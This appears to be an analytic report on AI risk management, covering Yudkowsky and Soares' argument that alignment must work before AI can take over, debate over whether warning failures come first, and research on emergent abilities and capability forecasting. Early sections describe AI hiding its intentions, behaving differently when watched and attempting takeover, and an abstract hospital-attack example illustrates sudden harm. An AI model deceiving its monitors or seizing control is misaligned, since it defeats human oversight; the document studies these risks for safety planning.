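Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take a much stronger position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, no AI can kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second. In a review of the book, Adler draws a comparison with test pilots, whose colleagues carry on the work when one of them dies, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave no one to do so.

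The book's online supplement, which a reader reproduced in a forum discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that testing can't close the gap. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it has no realistic chance of taking over, but they need to know what it will do when it has one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. Researchers might try to predict from an AI's internal workings what it would do with real power, but they would be relying on a theory that nobody had tested under those conditions. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but they have strong theories of how their machines work. Yudkowsky and Soares think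 AI researchers have nothing comparable.

This argument holds even if AI moves gradually from the first period to the second, because developers must still apply what they learned in one to the other. It also challenges the cycle's assumption that a sample behaves like the rest of the batch. That is true of bags of flour, which weigh the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI may behave differently when it is watched.

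Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed but denies that developers can learn nothing before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study them by ordinary trial and error. He worries more about motive, because companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less. The institutional problem is what matters for a management cycle, though, because a check that measures sales and customer complaints would find no problem.

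An alignment researcher in the *Non-review* discussion made the fullest case that warnings will come first. The researcher expected companies to release many generations of AI, with successively longer tasks and more responsibility. To take people by surprise, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if disaster came, they would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant pointed out that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try to take over anyway, because it expected stronger successors to replace it, and that the attempt would give people a warning.

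Others in the discussion were unconvinced. Each round of correction removes the failures that monitors can detect but may leave the ones they can't, and the monitors can't be fully tested until an AI can actually take over. One participant said that failures are already growing and that companies respond with one-off patches. If so, the problem is partly how companies run the cycle, since ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to remove the causes of a failure as well as correct it.

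According to a review of the book in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Some warning seems likely, because current models fail often and in public. But a warning helps only if people look for its cause and what they learn still applies to a more capable model. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons will still apply, and smaller failures can't settle whether they will.

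### What process management does to innovation

Research on ordinary companies also gives reason to doubt that the cycle can keep pace. Process management, the family of methods that includes total quality management and Six Sigma, shares its roots with plan-do-check-act. In *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management*, Benner and Tushman (2003) argue that these methods help organisations in stable conditions but are "fundamentally inconsistent with all but incremental innovation and change".

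Benner and Tushman had already looked for the effect in patents from the photography and paint industries between 1980 and 1999. *Process management and technological innovation* (2002) proposed that process management reduces variation in a company's routines and influences which innovations it selects. Both effects favour small improvements over exploration. The study found that in both industries, companies that did more process management produced more innovations that built on what they already knew, and that these made up a larger share of their total.

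The finding applies only partly to AI. It is a correlation from two industries that have little in common with AI development, and it concerns what companies invent, not how safely they manage their inventions. If process management had the same effect on a frontier developer's research, it might make the developer easier to govern, because its models would change in smaller steps. But if a developer applied the cycle only to safety, its safeguards could improve in small steps while its research made large jumps. The safety staff would keep refining their existing tests, because last year's results show how to improve those, and they would have no results to guide them on hazards they don't test for. This is an inference from Benner and Tushman's mechanism, and their patent data can't confirm it.

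As a possible solution, Benner and Tushman recommend shielding exploratory work from process management, so that one organisation can do both kinds of work. A developer could run its known tests through the cycle and let a separate team look for dangers nobody has described, without judging that team by how closely it follows a procedure.

### Four questions that divide the two sides

Nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether lessons from weaker AI hold for an AI able to take over. Much of the remaining disagreement, though, comes down to four questions of fact:

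- **Are the jumps real?** If capability follows steady curves, a developer can usually schedule its checks ahead of the danger. If it leaps, some models will be dangerous before their safeguards exist.
- **Can anyone forecast them?** A developer can prepare for a leap that it sees coming, and a smooth trend can still catch it out if it misjudges the slope.
- **How long does the response take?** The relevant time is the response lag, which runs from the moment a capability first exists until a safeguard against it is in force. Smooth growth defeats the cycle if models advance beyond what a safeguard was built for within that time.
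- **Do developers know the hazards in advance?** If they do, they can choose tests and safeguards before a model needs them. If they don't, even a fast cycle may measure the wrong things until something goes wrong.

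## Whether sudden gains are produced by the way they are measured

Much of the belief that AI abilities arrive in jumps comes from a set of 2022 charts that plotted test scores against the size of language models. Many of the lines stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose sharply. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that the scoring rules had produced the jumps and that the models had improved steadily. Later experiments suggest that scoring explains some jumps but not others. Whether scoring produced a jump matters less for safety than it seems, because an attack that needs every step to work is all-or-nothing, like a test that gives no partial credit.

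### The charts of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in training and by the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. These two measures usually rise together.

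The paper's main charts covered eight tests and five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. In each case, the model saw at most a few solved examples before answering a new question.

| Test | Scores near chance | Scores well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, LaMDA at 68 billion |
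| TruthfulQA, questions that invite a common falsehood | GPT-3 at every size, smaller Gopher models | Gopher at 280 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Models of about 10 billion or fewer | Models of 70 to 280 billion |
| Word in Context, on the meaning of a word in different sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at every size | PaLM at 540 billion |

In the last row, experts misjudged why a model failed. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suspected the model's basic design and suggested training a different kind. PaLM succeeded with much the same design at a greater scale, so the flat line was little help in predicting how the next model would perform.

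Model size did not reliably predict when an ability would appear. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, PaLM succeeded with 62 billion parameters where GPT-3 had failed with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues also sorted the BIG-Bench tests by how performance changed with scale, and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed sudden gains. They warned that risks might emerge in the same way as useful skills.

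Some gains looked sudden partly because of gaps in the data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example from three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The GPT-3 family had no model between the last two, so nobody could see whether the score jumped or rose gradually. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, a rise from 1% to 8% looks nearly flat, even though the larger model gets eight times as many answers right.

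### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The argument then has four steps:

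1. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and researchers have found that it roughly follows a power law, (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so *p* = e^(−loss). As the loss falls smoothly, *p* rises smoothly towards 1.
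3. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. The chance of that is about *p*^*L*.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

With ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same progress.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
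| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The exact-match score rises by 11 percentage points between the first two rows, where *p* rises by 30, but by 49 points between the last two, where *p* rises by only 15. The slope of *p*^*L* is *L* × *p*^(*L*−1), so an extra percentage point of *p* adds about 0.02 points to the score near *p* = 0.5 and about 6.3 points near *p* = 0.95.

The same arithmetic explains much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If each answer had three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The first gain, of 21 points, took roughly one doubling of the model's size, and the second, of 50 points, took nearly four. By this estimate, the underlying skill did not improve any faster as the model grew. The calculation is rough because it treats the digits of a sum as independent, when carrying makes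 them depend on one another. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this assumption is false in general, but they use it because it gives curves that look like the published ones.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. The usual rule gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.45 to 0.49 still gets no marks, but at 0.51 it gets full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend a continuous measure such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better.

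### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their idea on GPT-3 and its relative InstructGPT, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens somebody would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the models improved steadily instead. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance, and that exact-match scores fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*L* predicts.

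Next they surveyed BIG-Bench. If the model itself causes a jump, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric, but at most 5 of the 39 metrics they examined showed possible jumps. Among the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That percentage would be weaker evidence if the test designers used those two metrics most often. A more direct check changed only the metric. When Google's LaMDA models were scored on the same tasks with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, chance alone might produce some sharp-looking curves.

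The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced sudden gains in image models, where, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported them. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on one character at a time, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get several right in a row.

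The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular one. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, but an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI carried the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which rescored existing models on existing tests.

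### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the metric produces the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with model size even while scores stayed near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But on three tasks with written answers, metrics that gave partial credit rose as sharply as exact match. Many of the other jumps came from multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long string of correct tokens. All-or-nothing marking of each question only partly explains those jumps, because a test score averages over many questions and will jump only if models begin to answer many of them correctly at about the same size.

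Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds more systematically. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests in English and Chinese, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

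To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. A model that has learned nothing about a four-option question has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in one option at random, and 0.75 if it spreads its confidence evenly. It can therefore halve its error without learning anything. The models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. The same effect may account for part of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA, because Wei and colleagues had noticed that the larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities.

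Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a leap. A developer watching those four tests would have no warning of the bend, but would have some time to respond afterwards because scores climbed gradually. Other developers can't reuse the figure of 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also don't guarantee that larger models will cross more thresholds.

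The *p*^*L* argument requires *p* itself to rise smoothly, and sometimes it doesn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines small language models called Pythia, whose developers saved copies at many points during training. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence by a single token, so *L* was 1 and no probabilities were multiplied together. Even so, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the model's random starting values.

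At the same time, the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, switched from spreading their attention roughly evenly to picking out the tokens that mattered. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability at once. This is strong evidence of a real jump, though in simple tasks and in models with no more than 410 million parameters. The jump also happened during the training of a single model, whereas Wei's charts compared finished models of different sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

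Such jumps are compatible with the smooth fall in loss that Schaeffer and colleagues started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review of research on how models work internally, describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, because some appear more often in the training text than others. Similarly, a country's literacy rate can rise smoothly even though each child learns to read within a year or two. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They say it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

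*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, separates three cases: apparent jumps that come from the metric, the formation of a new mechanism, and changes that would be perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large model and that real models approach gradually. Wei's charts alone don't show which case applies, because all three can produce a line that is flat and then steep.

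### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides have been using the wrong test for emergence. In physics, emergence means that a system has become organised so that a simpler description is enough. An engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and volume without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden jump, and a jump doesn't prove it, since a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last loop and then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that an AI model has formed a new, compact representation of its subject. One candidate is a model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and appeared to build an internal picture of the board, although later work questioned how compact the picture was.

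*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This criterion doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever two switches are in different positions, and is otherwise off. Someone would have to see both switches to know whether the lamp is lit, because the position of one gives no information about it. Riedl has found information of this kind in groups of ten AI agents that had to choose numbers adding up to a hidden target, without seeing one another's choices. If dangerous abilities can arise in this way, a developer that tests only single agents could miss them.

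These definitions of emergence are better than Wei's, but a developer needs to know whether a capability can appear without warning. An unfinished program that suddenly starts working may not be emergent in Krakauer's sense, but if it carries out an attack, its victims will still have had no warning.

### When only the finished task does harm

The hospital break-in imagined earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose that it takes 20 steps and that one failed step ruins the attempt.

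| Chance that each step works | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 82% | Almost 100% |

The model's skill at each step improves gradually, but its chance of completing a single attempt rises from less than one in a thousand to about four in five. Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly say that the metric produced the sudden rise. The hospital would still lose its records, because the metric here measures the harm itself.

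Attackers who can keep trying become dangerous sooner. In the last column, the steep part of the curve comes between 0.7 and 0.8, when a single attempt still nearly always fails. A developer that gave the model one attempt at each test would conclude that the danger was a long way off. The right number of attempts depends on whether a failure alerts the defenders, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

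The ability to recover from mistakes can cause a jump even if the model gets no better at any single step. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model completes each with probability 0.8. If it can now notice a failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step works with probability 0.96, and the probability that the whole attack works rises from 0.012 to 0.44. A software tool that lets the model check its own work might have this effect as soon as somebody connects it.

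Other kinds of harm depend on how many mistakes a model makes, not on whether it makes any. Suppose a model writes a ten-step plan for a crime and gets each step right with probability 0.8. On average the plan contains two mistakes. A novice who can't spot them will fail about nine times in ten, while an expert may correct them in an afternoon. So the model is useful to the expert well before its exact-match score looks alarming. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric may depend on human preferences. For a safety test, it depends on the threat. Exact match suits a novice or an AI acting alone, while the number of errors suits a skilled person who wants help, so a developer worried about both threats needs both measures.

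### Watching the smoother quantity

The sceptics' work is useful even where the jump in danger is real, because the quantity behind the jump may change smoothly and can give warning. Suppose the flour mill's filling machine drifts, and the average bag weight falls week by week from 1,006 grams to 1,004, 1,002 and 1,000, while the standard deviation stays at 2 grams. The number of light bags in every 1,000 rises from about 1 to 23, 159 and 500. A manager who charted the average weight would see a steady decline from the start, while one who only counted light bags would think the trouble had come on suddenly.

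A developer can do the same with the hospital attack. It could test each of the 20 steps separately and raise the alarm when the model succeeds at 75% of them. If the chances are equal and independent, the whole attack would then work about three times in 1,000, so a test of 100 complete attempts would probably record no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for predicting how models will improve, and very large test sets if the scoring is all-or-nothing. It is harder to predict from an early signal when the model will be able to complete the whole attack.

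The average can mislead, though. If a model always succeeds at 19 of the 20 steps and always fails at the other, its average success rate is 95%. The formula would put the chance of a successful attack at 36%, but the real chance is zero. Once a new model can always do that step too, the chance rises to 100%, while the average rises by only five points. Developers should therefore report the weakest step as well as the average, and check whether a person or another program could do any step the model can't.

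Sometimes even a continuous measure stays flat before it rises, as in the experiments of Du and Baherwani. Researchers may then have to look inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a phenomenon called grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly learns to solve those too. In one such network, trained on a form of arithmetic, researchers worked out how the finished mechanism operated and then looked for it in earlier versions. They found that it had been growing gradually while the network was still doing badly on new examples. Tracking that growth could have given a warning that no test of the network's answers would provide.

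So far the method works mostly in hindsight, because researchers usually need to see the finished mechanism before they know what to measure. No one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to training large language models. Barez and colleagues warn that, until these results carry over, tests on a partly trained model offer only limited assurance about the final one. A developer that checks a model halfway through training has to check it again at the end, and can check only for the dangerous tasks it has thought to list.

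## Whether a sudden gain can be forecast

A sudden gain is a much smaller problem for a manager who knows when it is coming. A school that knows it will grow from 400 to 600 pupils on 1 September can hire teachers in the spring, while a school that gains ten pupils a month without anybody counting may run out of desks first. Similarly, a developer that knew its next model would be able to attack hospital networks could build filters and restrict access before training ended. Those preparations would be the same whether the ability had formed abruptly inside the model or only looked abrupt on a chart.

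A forecast has to come early enough for people to build a safeguard, so its range matters as much as its accuracy. In 2024, a method for predicting abilities that small models lack worked, at best, for models trained with about four times as much compute. By November 2026, another method had extended this range to about a hundred times as much compute on one test of school mathematics. The researchers did not test either method on a dangerous task.

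### What scaling laws predict

Developers can already forecast a model's training loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the usual formulas, known as scaling laws. The simplest relates the loss *L* to *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

*L*(*C*) = *c*/*C*^γ + *h*

The developer trains several small models and finds the constants *c*, γ and *h* by fitting a curve to their losses. The constant *h* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent. A second formula separates the number of parameters, *N*, from the number of tokens in the training text, *D*:

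*L*(*N*, *D*) = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *e*

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, which connects the two formulas. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 1.7, γ is 0.05 and a small model's loss is 2.7. The loss above the floor is then 1.0, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The total loss should fall to 2.59 after one tenfold increase and 2.49 after two. A developer can calculate this before training the larger models.

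A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, from recipes to computer code, so a model could become much better at breaking into networks while its loss barely moved. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models reveal about large ones, cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same. A developer that changes the data for its next model can't count on the same correspondence.

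### Why test scores are harder to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where in the scoring process predictability is lost. They ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely each question's score followed training compute, repeating the measurement at each stage of turning a model's raw probabilities into a mark.

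On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first stage was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For about 90% of the questions, this score had a correlation with compute above 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

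A model's score on a multiple-choice test is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. A small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the main wrong option 0.01, with the rest spread over words that aren't options. It gets the question right. A larger model might give them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a forecaster might have expected, but the model now gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible.

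They also found that the Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer's 2023 paper recommended, did not restore the link with compute. Changing the metric can therefore remove a jump from a chart but leave the next point hard to predict.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on difficult tests from scores on common ones, which avoided the step from loss to score. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight common tests and found that three underlying numbers explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone. Within each family, these numbers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but the researchers could place them all on the same curves.

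For most of their forecasts, they fitted S-shaped curves to the 47 weaker models and tested them on the 30 stronger ones. The curves worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, even though many of the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. The researchers also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which takes a series of actions by itself. They published their curves in May 2024, before new models came out, and by September the curves had correctly predicted results for several of these models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

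Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's scores on the common tests to place it on a curve, so they could make this forecast only after OpenAI had trained the model. A developer could use the method to decide which tests for dangerous capabilities to run first on a finished model. To plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, the developer would also have to forecast its scores on the common tests.

### Revealing an ability early

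Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case in which every available model still scores at chance. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in their instructions.
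2. Vary the number of examples, *D*, and record the loss *E* at which scores first rise above chance. More examples bring success earlier. The researchers fitted the curve *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *m*, where *k*, α and *m* are constants.
3. Follow the curve back to the handful of examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

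The researchers fitted their curves to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked. Its forecasts extended ahead by 4.3 times the compute on the MMLU exam questions, 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. These figures slightly overstate the method's reach, because on GSM8K one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

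Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold range that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, which was for abilities that smaller models already showed. They also tried a harder forecast, that models trained like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check it because the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion.

Fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. It also needs worked examples, often a few hundred in these experiments, and a collection of such examples for biological weapons would itself be a hazard.

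### When training depends on luck

Forecasters usually assume that a model's size and training data determine what it will be able to do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in early 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order in which it sees its examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

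A chart with one model at each size may therefore show a jump because, by chance, the smaller model was in the failing group and the next was in the successful one. With different seeds, the same sizes can produce a gentle slope. The share of successful copies mostly rose gradually, although none succeeded below a certain size. The researchers still found the two groups when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of loss, so the marking had not created them.

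The researchers reset the final layers of small Qwen2.5 models and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and exam questions, because training large language models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions with half a billion parameters split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Versions three times as large consistently scored around 25% or higher. The split largely reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

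If whether a model gains an ability depends partly on luck, a forecast should give a probability. If one training run in five at a certain size produces a dangerous ability, a developer that trains a single model of that size will miss the warning four times in five. Five runs would reveal it about two times in three, and ten runs about nine times in ten. Developers can afford to repeat runs for small models but not for a frontier model, so they will probably train the frontier model once and may get either outcome.

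### How often scores follow a clean trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

Small differences in method could also change the result. Two research groups used the same test of common-sense questions, but with different model designs and different numbers of answer options. One group found a clean trend and the other an uneven one. In another comparison, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss.

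Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if the scores fell on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This standard is strict because it excludes S-shaped curves, which Ruan and colleagues had extrapolated with some success. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Still, a safety team can't limit itself to tasks whose scores are easy to predict.

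Epoch AI's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance* reports that overall performance across many tasks was moderately predictable from compute, while performance on individual tasks was less predictable, though still better than chance. An average may be enough for an investor, but a developer worried about attacks on hospitals needs a forecast of the specific ability involved.

### What model size leaves out

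The scaling laws for loss describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score. They also let models reason at length before answering and connect them to tools. All three can raise a model's abilities without changing *N* or *D*, so a forecast based only on those two numbers will miss the gain.

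Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve defined by its ceiling, steepness and midpoint, and the early part of a training run closely predicted the rest. But different methods had different ceilings, and a method that looked better at small scale could be worse at large scale. So a developer can more easily forecast the rest of a run it has started than the result of a method it hasn't tried. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Its own laws held as compute increased up to a hundredfold, but this was in two test environments, not in language models.

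Researchers can predict the gain from longer reasoning if they can try the technique on weaker models first. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger models' performance on school mathematics would improve from writing out their steps, and from answering five times and taking the most common answer. They couldn't have done this for a technique that nobody had invented.

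Early models can also fail at tasks that require tools for reasons that have little to do with their potential. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked at models that had completed only the first stage of training. These models scored near zero on repairing faults in real software because they couldn't reliably issue commands to the tools. Programming tests without tools were inconsistent predictors of how the finished models would do. Across ten models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.83 for the best of these tests to −0.39 for HumanEval, which asks for short pieces of code. Two years earlier, Ruan and colleagues had found HumanEval one of the most informative tests for predicting agents' performance. They tested models after further training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer should recheck its indicators with each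 generation of models.

Yu and colleagues found a better indicator in the records of stronger models solving the same problems. They replayed each solution to its decisive step, the first after which the software passed its tests, and checked whether the early model could recognise or produce that step. Three versions of this check ranked the ten models in almost the same order as their later performance, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.99. The method needs a successful attempt to work from, so it is more useful to a developer that is catching up than to one whose model may be the first to do something.

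Developers planning safeguards may do better to forecast an upper limit on capability than a single score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper boundary of what models achieve after further training. If a typical model of a given size would fail at an attack but the best-trained models of that size would succeed, the developer should prepare for the best-trained models.

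### Longer forecasts in 2026

In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described predicting task scores reliably as a challenge. Two later studies extended the range of prediction by extracting information from models that can't yet solve the problems.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions. A model may recognise a good next step long before it can find the whole solution. Using this measure from the early part of one model's training, the researchers forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for forecasts from compute and 5.9 for forecasts from loss. In the later stage of training, where the model learned to reason, they used the measure to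 forecast only about twofold ahead.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the models help. In one version a model saw the beginning of a worked solution, in another it saw the solution with words blanked out, and in a third a stronger model influenced its choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra compute. The researchers could therefore fit a single curve to both:

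score = max(*F*, *B* + (*T* − *B*) × σ(*a* log *C* + *bH* + *c*))

Here *C* is compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. *B* and *T* are the bottom and top of the curve, *F* is the floor for models that can't do the task, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone.

The main trial used Delphi, a family of models built for studying scale. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 percentage points of the score of a model trained with 10^23, which solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Delphi models scored near zero on this test until training reached about 10^22 operations, a hundred times the limit for the models used in the forecast. Snell and colleagues had forecast across a gap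 of 3.9 times on the same test, though with different models and a different measure of success.

Ordinary curves can also predict sudden gains that don't happen. One such curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the largest would score almost 100% on competition mathematics, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

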